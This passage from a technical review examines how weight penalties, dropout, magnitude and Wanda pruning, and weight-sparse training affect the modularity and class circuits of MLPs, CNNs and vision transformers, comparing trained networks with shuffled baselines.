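Balancing can also raise the n-cut. Suppose all of a neuron's inputs come from its own group and its outputs go equally to both groups. If its incoming weights are large and its outgoing weights are small, little of its edge weight crosses the boundary between groups. Balancing enlarges the outgoing weights relative to the incoming ones, so a larger share crosses. An L1 penalty has a similar effect but equalizes the sums of absolute values, so incoming and outgoing weights each contribute half of a hidden neuron's degree in the weight graph.

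Filan and colleagues didn't rescale these networks by a common rule before measuring them, so some of the differences in the table may come from balancing. It is hard to estimate how much of the differences balancing explains. At their learning rate and penalty strength, plain gradient descent would have removed well under 1% of the initial imbalance, but Adam can change unevenly scaled weights much faster.

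### Aligned neurons

Weight decay can also make neurons into copies of one another, as dropout does. Xu and colleagues studied this in a network with one input and one output,

f(x) = a₁ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₘReLU(wₘx + bₘ).

Each neuron's pair (w, b) is a vector with length r and direction θ. Neurons with the same direction differ only in scale.

Weight decay shortens an arrow without turning it. Its effect on direction is indirect, as the equation for a neuron's direction shows:

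dθ/dt = −2(a/r) × q′(θ).

Here q(θ) is the average, over the training examples, of the network's error times the output of a neuron with direction θ and length 1, and q′ is the slope of q. If the network fits its data perfectly, the error is zero, so q is zero everywhere and the neurons stop turning. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit by pulling the predictions toward zero, and the small remaining error keeps the neurons turning. Neurons with positive outgoing weights move toward the low points of q, and those with negative outgoing weights move toward its high points. Since q has a limited number of these points, many neurons can end up with the same direction.

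In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden neurons and large initial weights on four examples, using weight decay. The training error reached its minimum after 447 updates, when the neurons still pointed in many directions. The neurons' contributions then shrank until about update 16,000. Their directions kept moving closer together until training ended at update 80,000. By then, the active neurons had formed two main groups and one much weaker group. Without weight decay, the same network also fit the data quickly, but its neurons never aligned.

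Because alignment appeared late in training, this mechanism probably did not affect the MLPs that Filan and colleagues trained. The learning rate times λ times the number of steps gives a rough measure of cumulative decay. This product was 1.6 at update 16,000 in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, about 3,000 times the value of roughly 0.0005 in the MNIST MLPs before pruning. The comparison is imperfect because Adam applies the penalty unevenly. Networks trained for much longer, or with much stronger decay, would be more likely to align.

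Xu and colleagues also tested AdamW on a small two-layer transformer. In each sequence, two special tokens specified the fixed amounts to add to a number. They trained the transformer from the same initial weights with no decay and with a decay coefficient of 0.8. With decay, many rows of the query and key matrices, which determine where attention goes, became aligned, and accuracy on two unseen pairs of special tokens was substantially higher. This shows that decoupled decay can accompany alignment in a transformer, but they ran each setting only once, and their theory doesn't cover transformers. They measured how well the rows aligned, but not whether the network divided into groups.

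Alignment may help explain why L2 raised Q in the MNIST networks of Lange and colleagues. If the L2 penalty aligned neurons, their activations would rise and fall together, and Q for similarity of behavior could rise without any separation of functions. Lange and colleagues had expected L2 to have little effect because rotating a layer's weights, so that each neuron becomes a mixture of several others, doesn't change the sum of squared weights, whereas groups depend on what each individual neuron does. But rotating the neurons before a ReLU generally changes the network's function, so some arrangements can still fit the data better than others with the same penalty.

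Lange and colleagues expected L1 to have a stronger effect because they thought it would thin out the connections between subnetworks. The effect was surprisingly weak, even though they increased the penalty a thousandfold, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻². They note that L1 and L2 left similar fractions of the weights within 0.001 of zero, which may explain why the two penalties had similar results. Every L1 network also had a mild L2 penalty, so the experiments did not fully separate their effects.

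With the strongest L1 penalties, the upstream and downstream groupings of neurons agreed moderately well, but only for the downstream measures that were not normalized. In other cases, the groupings differed greatly, so this finding is more encouraging for removal.

### Tasks with separate parts

Filan and colleagues' best evidence that penalties can accompany real structure comes from the polynomial task, whose outputs are sums of reusable terms. After pruning, all ten penalized networks scored below all their shuffles, by an average of 1.80 with L1 and 1.36 with L2. The gap was 1.29 with no penalty, so only L1 clearly increased it. Before pruning, the gap was 1.75 with L2 and 0.38 with no penalty. Most of the L2 gap remained after pruning, unlike in the small CNNs, so disconnected fragments are a less likely explanation here.

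The penalized networks also fit the polynomials less well. Before pruning, their average squared error on test data was 0.32 with L1 and 0.14 with L2, against 0.05 with no penalty. Always guessing each output's average would give an error of about 13.5, so the penalized networks had still learned most of the task. Filan and colleagues do not explain why the penalties had such different effects here and on images. A penalty may remove unneeded connections between terms that the network can compute separately, whereas a digit classifier may have no comparable parts.

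But an L2 penalty doesn't always produce modules, even when the task has separate parts. In experiments by Qian and colleagues on four unrelated functions, noise equivalent to a plain L2 penalty left the functions mixed. A penalty combining squared weights with squared activations did separate them, and it also worked in deep ReLU networks. Penalizing activity alone could also lead to a modular solution, but the combined penalty avoids dead neurons, because the penalty on a neuron's activity almost disappears when its outgoing weights are near zero, so the neuron can become active again.

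Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, directly tested how weight penalties affect function. Their MLP had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and received two 7-bit binary numbers, a and b. It had to output the last seven bits of five results at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each result had its own block of outputs, but all five shared the hidden layers. For each network, they generated 5,000 pairs of numbers and trained on half of them for 5,000 epochs, using Adam with the penalty in the loss. They repeated each condition 30 times.

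To find out which weights each rule used, they set one weight at a time to zero and measured the average squared change in that rule's outputs. For each rule, they selected the quarter of the weights in each matrix with the largest effects, leaving out any whose effect was negligible. They then set all the other weights to zero and tested the remaining subnetwork on all five rules.

They measured specialization with a score M. If pᵣ is rule r's share of a weight's total importance, counting only the rules that selected the weight, then the weight's specialization is

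z = (p₁² + … + p₅² − 1/5) / (4/5).

This is 1 if the weight matters to only one rule, 0 if it matters equally to all five, and 0.375 if it matters equally to two. M is the average of z over a matrix, weighted by importance.

| Strength of L1 penalty | M, first hidden matrix | M, second hidden matrix | M, third hidden matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 1 | – | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 5 | – | – | 0.88 |
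| 10 | – | – | 0.87 |

The table gives the medians Shi and colleagues report for the end of training. Specialization increased most in the deepest hidden matrix, where M rose from 0.28 with no penalty to 0.88 at strength 5. The increase took time, and at strength 5 M was still only 0.52 after 1,000 epochs. The second matrix reached intermediate values and leveled off, while the first stayed weakly specialized at every strength. The network therefore seems to process the rules together in its early layers and separately in later ones.

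M has no baseline for chance, so its middle values are hard to interpret. If each rule selected a random quarter of the weights and all selected weights were equally important, M would be about 0.51. The value of 0.28 with no penalty therefore suggests that the rules relied on the same weights more than they would by chance. The 0.88 is well above this baseline, but the baseline doesn't apply exactly at high penalty strengths, where far fewer than a quarter of the weights have a non-negligible effect.

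Without a penalty, subnetworks that kept about a quarter of the weights only partly preserved their rules. At a penalty strength of 1, subnetworks of similar size were much more accurate. At strength 5, much smaller subnetworks performed nearly as well as the full network on their own rules but worse on the others.

Shi and colleagues then connected subnetworks to compute a(a + b) in two new ways. In one, the addition subnetwork passed a + b to the multiplication subnetwork. In the other, separate subnetworks computed a² and ab, and the addition subnetwork added them. Both worked without retraining, and at strengths 5 and 10 they were at least as accurate on this rule as the original network. This is better evidence of reusable parts than M, because a subnetwork has to work on another subnetwork's output.

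L2 had less effect than L1. At strength 5, subnetworks trained with L2 kept substantially more weights, were less accurate on their own rules, and had lower M in the deeper matrices. A penalty on the square roots of the weights gave results similar to L1. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference between L1 and L2 to L1 setting weights to exactly zero. In a simplified linear model, they show that L1 can recover exactly the connections each task needs if the needed inputs are strong enough and sufficiently distinct from the others. L2 instead tends to give an irrelevant input a small nonzero weight, so used and unused connections are not clearly separated. They suggest that later layers specialize more because their inputs are easier to tell apart.

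However, the two penalties in this comparison weren't equally strong. With the same coefficient, L2 pushes a weight of 0.05 toward zero only a tenth as hard as L1 does. A stronger L2 penalty might have narrowed the difference in results, although it still wouldn't favor exact zeros. The penalty strengths also can't be compared directly with those of Filan and colleagues, because Shi and colleagues averaged the penalty over each matrix instead of summing it, and the "5" in their results corresponds to a coefficient of 1 in training.

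They found task-selective subnetworks in three other settings: Boolean logic, arithmetic on pairs of MNIST digits, and a very small transformer. Performance on the other rules fell by different amounts in different tasks. They compared penalty types and strengths only in the MLP trained on binary arithmetic, so the finding that L1 outperforms L2 comes from one kind of network and one set of rules.

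The accuracy figures can also mislead because Shi and colleagues count individual bits. Random guessing gets half of them right, so a subnetwork can score well above zero on a rule it cannot compute. They also used the same held-out examples to choose the weights and test the subnetworks. In a related experiment, they trained networks at a stronger setting and gave one rule five times as much weight in the loss. Even in the conditions with the clearest specialization, a subnetwork's accuracy relative to the full network was only 16 to 19 percentage points higher on its own rule than on the others.

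The main limitation for removing a capability is that Shi and colleagues kept one rule's weights and deleted everything else, which is the reverse of what removal requires. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. If two sets of weights can each compute a², keeping either set preserves the rule, but deleting only one set doesn't remove the rule. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that testing weights one at a time can also miss such backups. Because the early layers are shared, deleting every weight that a² uses would probably damage ab and a + b as well, so the specialized weights in the deepest hidden layer would be a more promising target. Those weights are scattered connections, and Shi and colleagues did not test whether they belong to a separate group of neurons.

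## Magnitude pruning

Magnitude pruning lowered the average n-cut of every type of network that Filan and colleagues trained without a weight penalty. But in their image-classifying MLPs, removing the same number of weights from anywhere in the network would cause most of the drop. Only the rest of the drop is evidence that pruning makes groups of neurons more distinct, and its size varies a lot between types of network.

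### The procedure

Filan and colleagues trained each MLP for 20 epochs, then pruned it gradually over 20 more. They followed Zhu and Gupta's schedule, raising the sparsity every ten steps, but deleted the smallest half of the weights at the start, so 85% of the weights were gone by the halfway point and 90% by the end. They took the initial sparsity of 50% and the final sparsity of 90% from a software tutorial. They trained the small CNNs for 10 epochs before pruning and 10 during it, and the VGGs for 200 before and 50 during.

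If every layer loses the same share of its connections, 90% sparsity leaves about 6,554 of the 65,536 connections between two hidden layers, or roughly 26 into each neuron. Average test accuracy on MNIST rose from 98.0% before pruning to 98.4% after.

### Fewer connections, lower n-cuts

Random deletions would lower the n-cut too. Suppose a neuron has 256 equally strong connections from a layer that divides evenly into 12 groups. It has about 21 connections from each group, so no group fits it better than another. If random deletion leaves 26 connections, the neuron has about two from each group on average, but by chance it will usually have at least four from one of them, and a clustering algorithm can put the neuron in that group.

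Shuffled copies can be used to measure this effect because they have as many zeros as the trained network, but in random positions. On MNIST, pruning lowered the n-cut of the shuffled copies by 0.98, from 10.17 to 9.18, and that of the trained networks by 1.14, from 10.02 to 8.88. Sparsity and the sizes of the remaining weights can therefore account for about 86% of the trained networks' drop on MNIST, and 88% on Fashion-MNIST.

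The remainder appears as a wider gap between the trained networks and their shuffled copies. A positive gap in the table means that the trained networks had a lower n-cut on average than the shuffled copies.

| Network and task | Gap before pruning | Gap after pruning | Below all 50 shuffles, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 0.14 | 0.30 | 5 of 5 / 5 of 5 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 0.20 | 0.35 | 5 of 5 / 5 of 5 |
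| MLP, two digits of the same class | 0.06 | 0.11 | 2 of 5 / 3 of 5 |
| MLP, adding two digits | 0.44 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 / 5 of 5 |
| MLP, polynomials | 0.38 | 1.29 | 5 of 5 / 5 of 5 |
| Smaller MLP, 7 × 7 MNIST | 0.02 | 0.32 | 2 of 10 / 4 of 10 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | −0.01 | −0.43 | 0 of 5 / 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 0.03 | −0.32 | 1 of 5 / 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | −4.37 | −4.53 | 0 of 5 / 0 of 5 |
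| VGG with dropout, CIFAR-10 | −0.56 | 1.64 | 0 of 5 / 5 of 5 |

The gap widened in every MLP experiment, and most of all on the polynomials, where sparsity explains only about half of the drop in n-cut. Pruning also had a large effect on MLPs that Filan and colleagues initialized with clusters. Before training, they randomly assigned every hidden neuron to one of ten groups, then multiplied the weights between groups by 0.6 and those within groups by 4.6. The gap was 1.35 after ordinary training on MNIST. Pruning raised it to 3.45, with a crossing share of 48% and no loss of accuracy. Pruning seems to amplify groups that are already there, which makes sense because it removes the weakest links first and links between groups start out weaker.

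I would not read the table as a clean measurement of pruning, though.

The pruned networks had trained for 40 epochs, twice as many as the unpruned ones, so some of the wider gap may come from the extra training. Filan and colleagues did not train any networks for the full 40 epochs without pruning. The number of groups also matters. With four groups, as in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, the gap on Fashion-MNIST shrank from 0.14 to 0.11 during pruning.

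### The pattern of zeros and the surviving weights

Shuffling only the surviving weights, while keeping the pruned connections at zero, helps distinguish the part of the gap due to which connections survived from the part due to which of them are strong.

Filan and colleagues show a few representative MLPs in which the pattern of zeros is more clusterable than a random pattern, and they suggest that pruning removes the right weights to promote clusterability. The results for individual networks in the 2020 paper's tables are less consistent. Each row below averages ten pruned networks, with four groups.

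| Networks | Trained n-cut | Surviving weights shuffled | All weights shuffled | Below every pattern-keeping shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no dropout | 2.000 | 2.068 | 2.042 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST, dropout | 1.840 | 1.905 | 2.037 | 9 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, no dropout | 1.880 | 1.943 | 1.993 | 0 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 1.726 | 1.794 | 2.015 | 7 of 10 |

The sizes of the surviving weights lower the n-cut by 0.06 to 0.07 in every row, but the contribution of the pattern of surviving connections varies much more. With dropout, the pattern accounts for two thirds of the gap on MNIST and three quarters on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST without dropout, the pattern is slightly less clusterable than a random one, and this holds for nine of the ten networks. So magnitude pruning does not always remove the right weights for clusterability. One possible reason is that the surviving connections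 concentrate on a few useful neurons, such as those for central pixels, so any split of those neurons cuts many connections.

The Fashion-MNIST networks without dropout are a weak case for a different reason. All ten beat every full shuffle, but none beat every pattern-keeping shuffle, because a few of those shuffles happened to split into clusters very well.

On the harder CIFAR-10 task, MLPs trained without dropout were less clusterable than their shuffles before pruning (2.43 against 2.25, where lower means more clusterable). Pruning narrowed the gap to 0.06, but the networks were still no more clusterable than their shuffles.

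### Convolutional, recurrent and randomly wired networks

Pruning left the small CNNs less clusterable than random shuffles of their own weights. On MNIST, their crossing share fell from 89% to 87%, while the shuffles' share fell from 89% to 84%. Filan and colleagues do not explain this. The way the graph represents weights may account for part of the difference from MLPs. An edge between two channels represents nine weights and disappears only if pruning deletes all nine. Random pruning at 90% sparsity would remove about 39% of edges, and many of the rest would keep only one or two weights. The strongest of the surviving edges may also meet at the same few channels, as they probably do in networks with an L1 penalty. The larger VGGs became more clusterable than their shuffles only with both pruning and dropout.

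*Pruning Increases Orderedness in Weight-Tied Recurrent Computation* (Song, 2025) studied networks in which every neuron connects to every other. It measured the share of connection weight that runs forward when the neurons are put in the best possible order. Keeping only the largest half of the weights during training raised this share by 0.12 on one toy task and 0.09 on another, while the same pruning raised it by only 0.04 in an untrained network. The results varied widely between runs, and the measure does not show whether the neurons form separate groups.

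In *Application of discrete Ricci curvature in pruning randomly wired neural networks*, Elumalai, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues (2025) deleted connections from randomly wired classifiers of chest x-rays. In one type of wiring, the average Q rose from 0.27 to between 0.33 and 0.40, depending on how they chose the connections. It also rose in the other two types. They deleted the connections before training and chose them by their position in the graph, not by weight magnitude. They did not compare this with random deletion, which would probably raise Q for the same reason that it lowers the n-cut.

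### Pruning a vision transformer

None of these experiments tested whether pruning simplifies what a network does. Zhang tested this in 2026 on DeiT-III, a transformer trained on ImageNet that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Zhang also repeated the main comparisons on a related model, DeiT-B.

Zhang used magnitude pruning and a newer method called Wanda. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the activation it receives, then removes the lowest-scoring weights into each neuron. The small example network can illustrate a weakness of magnitude pruning that Wanda avoids. The network's weights are 1 within the two groups and 0.25 between them, so deleting the smaller half of the weights in each layer leaves two separate chains, a1–b1–c1 and a2–b2–c2.

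Multiplying b1's incoming weights by 5 and dividing its outgoing weights by 5 leaves the network's function unchanged, but magnitude pruning then keeps both connections into b1 and both connections out of b2. Neuron b1 has no outputs and b2 has no inputs, so nothing can pass through the network. Its graph still has an n-cut of zero, as the graph of the two working chains does. Wanda would keep the two chains with or without the rescaling if b1 and b2 had similar activations in the original network, because b1's larger activation after rescaling makes up for its smaller outgoing weights.

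After pruning, Zhang trained the surviving weights for two epochs to recover accuracy. Some models trained on the correct labels, and others trained by distillation, learning to copy the original model's predictions. Zhang also trained an unpruned copy on the labels for two epochs as a control, which the earlier MLP experiments lacked. The table covers the original model and the models given the extra training on labels.

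| Model | Accuracy | Gap to full shuffles | Gap to pattern-keeping shuffles | Change in circuit size, percentage points | Accuracy kept after losing 10% of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% | 0.27 | – | – | 76% |
| Finetuned, unpruned | 81.6% | 0.27 | – | +0.24 | 74% |
| Wanda, 70% sparse | 80.4% | 0.54 | 0.33 | +0.75 | 50% |
| Magnitude, 70% sparse | 80.3% | 0.48 | 0.39 | +2.12 | 50% |
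| Wanda, 90% sparse | 61.5% | 1.03 | 0.48 | +0.72 | 2% |

### More modular weights

Zhang split each of the model's 12 MLP blocks into 12 groups and averaged the gap between the blocks and their shuffled copies. The gap stayed at 0.27 after finetuning alone and after pruning to 30% sparsity, then rose to 0.35 at 50%, 0.54 at 70% and 1.03 at 90%. Finetuning alone did not raise the gap, so the extra training does not explain the increase.

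At 70% sparsity with Wanda, the gap to shuffles that kept the zeros in place was 0.33. The pattern of zeros therefore contributed 0.21, most of the 0.27 that pruning added. With magnitude pruning, the pattern contributed only 0.09 of the 0.21 added, and the arrangement of the surviving weights contributed the rest.

The increase varied between blocks. At 70% sparsity with Wanda, the gap was 0.83 in one block and 0.06 in another. Small fragments may also account for some of the increase. Groups with fewer than 1% of a block's nodes made up 20% of the groups in the original model and about 40% in the models pruned with Wanda, or roughly five groups out of 12 instead of two or three. A few more nearly disconnected fragments could produce a difference of this size. Zhang does not report how many fragments the shuffled copies had, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap reflects larger groups.

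### Class circuits that did not shrink

Zhang then looked for class circuits. A class circuit is a small set of nodes that still reproduces the model's decisions about one class, such as whether an image shows an alligator, when every other node is held at its average activation. There were 74,160 nodes in total, including MLP neurons, attention heads, and the inputs and outputs of each block.

To find a circuit, Zhang gave every node a switch and trained the switches to minimize

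(error in reproducing the model's decision) + λ × (approximate number of nodes kept).

The comparison between models needed some care, because circuit size depends on how one searches. Zhang took three main precautions:

- The circuits had to match the model's own decisions, even when the model was wrong. Otherwise a circuit could gain by correcting the model's mistakes.
- Transformers contain a step called LayerNorm, which rescales activations to a standard spread. Removing nodes shrinks the spread, so LayerNorm amplifies whatever is left, and a few nodes can stand in for many. Zhang blocked this amplification.
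- A circuit can be smaller just because it reproduces its model less well. Zhang trimmed the circuits for each class until they all agreed with their models to the same degree, after correcting for agreement by chance.

Across 100 classes, the average circuit in the original model contained 15.0% of the nodes, or about 11,000. In the four models pruned with Wanda, the average was 15.6% to 15.9%. When Zhang directly compared the original, the finetuned copy and the 70%-sparse Wanda model, finetuning increased the average by 0.24 percentage points and pruning increased it by another 0.58.

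The pruned circuits contained about a third as many weights as the original circuits at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but the whole model had lost weights at about the same rate. The circuits held 22.8% of all weights in the original model and 24% to 25% of the surviving weights in the pruned models. The lower counts alone therefore don't show that pruning made the decisions much simpler, because it removed similar proportions of weights from the circuits and the rest of the model.

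Pruning also did not separate the circuits for different classes. In the original model, 2.66% of the nodes belonged to at least 90% of the class circuits, about 14 times as many as in random circuits of the same size. This shared core was slightly larger in every pruned model. At 90% sparsity, it was also about 11% larger relative to the size of the circuits. Circuits for related classes overlapped more than those for unrelated classes, both before and after pruning.

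The evidence that circuits did not shrink is stronger than the evidence that they grew. Zhang tried other penalties, other levels of agreement and the second transformer, and no variant gave a clear decrease. However, the growth at 90% sparsity disappeared when Zhang replaced the activations of removed nodes with their activations on other images instead of their average activations. The search is also sensitive to details that should not matter, such as the order of the images. The circuits of one 90%-sparse model were 1.5 points larger than the original's when the images were shuffled, but 6.1 points larger when all the images of a class came first. Even with the same order, two searches on the same model found circuits that agreed in size but shared only some of their nodes.

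The finetuned control was also needed to interpret other measures. Neurons in the last block were less class-specific in the pruned models than in the original, but finetuning without pruning reduced their specificity even more. A comparison with the original alone would have made the effect of the extra training look like an effect of pruning.

### The restoration test

To test whether these circuits contain what a class depends on or are a product of the search, Zhang pruned the model to 70% sparsity in one step, with no further training. For each class, Zhang then restored some of the deleted weights to their original values and measured how much of the lost confidence in the correct class returned.

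Restoring weights that connect two nodes of the class's own circuit, about 4% of the weights in the model's blocks, undid 93% of the total damage after Wanda pruning and 81% after magnitude pruning. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, or between randomly chosen nodes, undid at most 42%.

Wanda reduced accuracy most on American alligators, from 92% to 48%. Restoring the circuit for that class brought accuracy back to 92%.

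To check whether the deleted weights inside a circuit were simply more important, Zhang compared them with deleted weights outside it that came from the same layers and had similar pruning scores. Restoring the circuit's weights undid 94% of the damage from Wanda, while restoring the same number of outside weights undid 8%. The repair rarely caused images of other classes to be misclassified as the circuit's class, so it did not work by pushing every image toward that class. Restoring some weights that Zhang chose by their gradients did cause such errors.

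The circuits therefore contain weights that matter for their classes, so their unchanged size is harder to dismiss as an artifact. The test shows that restoring a circuit repairs its class, but not that deleting the circuit would remove only that class. The shared core suggests that deletion would also damage other classes.

### Fragile networks

Further damage reduced accuracy much more in pruned networks. When Zhang held a random 10% of nodes at their average activations, the original model kept 76% of its accuracy. The 70%-sparse models kept 50% to 55% of theirs, and the 90%-sparse models kept almost none.

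This fragility can make a pruned model look easier to interpret. One standard test of an explanation is to delete the pixels it marks as important and measure how fast the model loses confidence. Pruned models lost confidence faster, which would normally indicate a better explanation, but they also did so when Zhang deleted pixels in random order. The explanation's advantage over random order fell from 0.18 in the original model to 0.01 at 90% sparsity.

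Pruning made the weights look easier to separate but left the network less able to work without any one of its parts, which is a problem for anyone who wants to delete a capability. In this respect, pruning is the opposite of dropout.

### Networks trained to be sparse

Networks that are sparse during training can have small circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. The share they kept shrank during training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

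This is also a form of magnitude pruning, but Zhang fixed the set of surviving weights before finetuning, whereas in the models of Gao and colleagues a weight at zero still receives updates and can return if its magnitude exceeds that of a surviving weight. Training can therefore keep changing which connections exist.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well enough, again holding all nodes outside it at their average values. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits of dense models that predicted code equally well.

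Some circuits were small enough to understand completely. One model used 12 nodes and nine connections to decide whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, another records which kind it was, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. The four main components have only 41 connections in the whole network.

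A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Zhang's results are a reason to be cautious about the factor of 16, because it is based on the number of connections, and sparse models have fewer connections everywhere. A circuit of 12 nodes is small by any measure, but its task, choosing between two quotation marks, is much easier than recognizing an alligator.

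Jacob Drori's 2026 forum post, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, raised the more basic objection that a circuit might be easy to understand but explain the model wrongly. According to Zhang's summary, a circuit found by training switches can follow rules that the full model does not use, exploit LayerNorm's rescaling, and behave differently from the model on new inputs.

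Zhang found that this can happen in the vision transformer. In one test, Zhang trained the switches to make the model assign images of one class to an unrelated class, which the full model does not do. The resulting circuits kept 19% of the nodes and succeeded on 93% of new images, so choosing which nodes to keep was enough to create a new rule. In another test, circuits trained on the correct labels lost 23 percentage points of accuracy when Zhang prevented LayerNorm from rescaling what was left.

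Gao and colleagues found that deleting only the circuit's nodes, with the rest of the network intact, severely damaged performance on the task. This shows that those nodes are necessary for the task, but not that they work the same way in the full model as in the circuit. Their better evidence comes from a circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that long lists would dilute this signal and cause mistakes, and the complete model did make those mistakes. This supports their explanation of that circuit, but does not show whether their explanations of the other circuits are correct.

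### Organizing a computation or thinning it

Zhang hypothesizes that sparse training and pruning differ because a network that is sparse while it learns has to organize its computation around a small number of connections. Pruning after training removes connections from a computation that was organized without that limit. Magnitude pruning and Wanda both select weights without regard to which class they serve, so there is no reason to expect either method to separate the classes.

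The MLP results are compatible with this. Pruning had its largest effects where groups probably existed already, such as in the polynomial task and in networks that began with groups. But those networks were still training at a normal pace during pruning, so they could reorganize. Zhang's models trained for only two epochs at a very low learning rate. Slower pruning with more training might give a different result in a transformer.

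Work by Yan and colleagues (2026), which Zhang cites, complicates the hypothesis. They rewrote the weights of already trained language models as products of sparse matrices and found smaller circuits without training a sparse model from scratch. Their method creates new units instead of keeping the original neurons. An ordinary network's computation may therefore be simpler than it appears from its neurons, and pruning may fail partly because it keeps those neurons.

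Zhang proposes testing this hypothesis directly by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the beginning and comparing its class circuits with those of the pruned models, but did not run the experiment. If the hypothesis holds, obtaining small circuits will take a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues describe their sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and they have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

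## How large and how stable the effects are

To put these results on one scale, the table converts some of the n-cuts that Filan and colleagues measured with 12 groups into crossing shares. The crossing share is the average share of a group's edge weight that leads out of the group. The "clusterable start" networks are the MLPs whose initial weights already formed groups.

| Network | Crossing share | Shuffled copies |
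|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP, untrained | 85–87% | – |
| MNIST MLP, trained | 84% | 85% |
| MNIST MLP, trained and pruned | 74% | 77% |
| MNIST MLP, trained with dropout and pruned | 70% | 77% |
| MNIST MLP, clusterable start, trained and pruned | 48% | 77% |
| VGG, trained with dropout and pruned | 53% | 66% |

Training, dropout and pruning together lowered the crossing share of the MNIST MLPs by about 16 percentage points. A little over half of that drop would remain if the weights were randomly rearranged.

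Even the networks with the lower crossing shares are far from dividing into separate groups. The crossing share counts links inside a group twice, so at 70% the links leading out of a typical group have more than four times the total weight of the links inside it. In the pruned VGGs with dropout, the links leading out have more than twice the weight of those inside.

### Significant but small

The pruned MLPs without dropout averaged only 2.5 points below their shuffled copies, but that gap is about ten standard deviations. Each n-cut sums over tens of thousands of surviving connections, so random differences mostly cancel out and shuffled copies have similar n-cuts. Similarly, a million tosses would easily reveal the bias of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time.

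The vision transformer is a more extreme case. The n-cuts of Zhang's shuffled copies had a standard deviation of about 0.002. The gap between the original model and these copies was 0.27, over 100 times as large, but it amounts to a difference of 2.3 percentage points in crossing share. In the same way, many networks in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* scored below all their shuffled copies but were still rather monolithic, as the paper acknowledges.

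### Directions by treatment and architecture

The next table shows how much each treatment changed the crossing share, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the network became more clusterable. The "after pruning" rows compare pruned networks with and without the treatment. The word in parentheses shows whether the treated networks averaged below or above their shuffled copies, and an asterisk marks an effect that changed sign after pruning. The MLPs and small CNNs were trained on MNIST, and the VGGs on CIFAR-10. For the vision transformer, Zhang reports only gaps to shuffled copies, so the entry shows how much the gap grew at 70% sparsity.

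| Treatment | MLP | Small CNN | VGG | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, before pruning | −0.5 (below) | 0.0 (level) | +5.5 (above) | – |
| Dropout, after pruning | −4.4 (below) | −1.6 (above) | −14.9* (below) | – |
| L1, before pruning | −8.0 (above) | −3.1 (above) | −24.1 (above) | – |
| L1, after pruning | +9.9* (above) | −9.6 (above) | −28.6 (above) | – |
| L2, before pruning | −3.2 (above) | −22.0 (below) | +3.0 (above) | – |
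| L2, after pruning | −4.5 (below) | +2.4* (above) | +4.7 (above) | – |
| Magnitude pruning alone | −9.5 (below) | −1.9 (above) | −0.5 (above) | gap grew by 1.8 (below) |

In each of the three older architectures, the effect of one treatment changes sign, and it is a different treatment each time. On Fashion-MNIST, the L1 effect in MLPs and the L2 effect in small CNNs also change sign, though the L2 effect after pruning is only 0.6 points. Testing a single architecture at a single stage could easily have led to the wrong general conclusion about any of the three treatments.

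Pruning alone lowered the crossing share in all three architectures, as did dropout in networks that were later pruned. But the small CNNs still had a higher crossing share than their shuffled copies, and pruning alone barely changed it in the VGGs. The two largest reductions, in VGGs with an L1 penalty, are the least convincing, because shuffling the same weights gave a far lower crossing share.

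### Interactions

Dropout and pruning together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. In the VGGs, dropout alone raised the crossing share by 5.5 points and pruning alone lowered it by 0.5, but the combination lowered it by 15.4. The combination also changed the share by more than the sum of the separate effects in the MLPs (14.0 points, against 10.0) and in the small CNNs (3.5, against 1.9).

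The shuffled scores of the VGGs trained without dropout suggest that these networks have a few very large weights. If so, deleting the small weights would barely change the graph. That would explain why pruning had so little effect without dropout, but not why the connections that remain after pruning in the dropout networks form groups.

L1 and pruning offset each other in the MLPs. On MNIST, either one alone lowered the crossing share by 8 to 10 points, but networks with both had a share of 84%, almost exactly the same as networks with neither. An estimate of one treatment's effect is therefore of little use unless you know what else the developers did to the network.

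### Spread between runs

For pruned MLPs, dropout's effect is large compared with the differences between training runs. Filan and colleagues trained five networks with dropout and five without on each of four tasks: MNIST, counting vertical lines, and two mixtures of digit and line images. Dropout lowered the average crossing share by 4.0 to 8.5 points, while the standard deviation across runs was 0.4 to 1.6 points.

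The effect also hardly depends on the number of groups. In pruned MLPs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, dropout lowered the crossing share by about 4 to 5 points whether the researchers looked for 4, 7, 10 or 12 groups. (The first three results come from the same networks, so they are not independent.)

On the harder CIFAR-10 task, the n-cuts of pruned MLPs trained without dropout varied about four times as much between runs as on MNIST. Even so, the 2020 paper reports essentially no overlap between the n-cuts of networks trained with and without dropout on any of its three datasets.

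The VGGs trained with both dropout and an L2 penalty also seem to vary a lot. After pruning, the five networks scored on average about ten standard deviations below their shuffled copies. But one network did not score below all of its shuffled copies, so it was probably very different from the other four.

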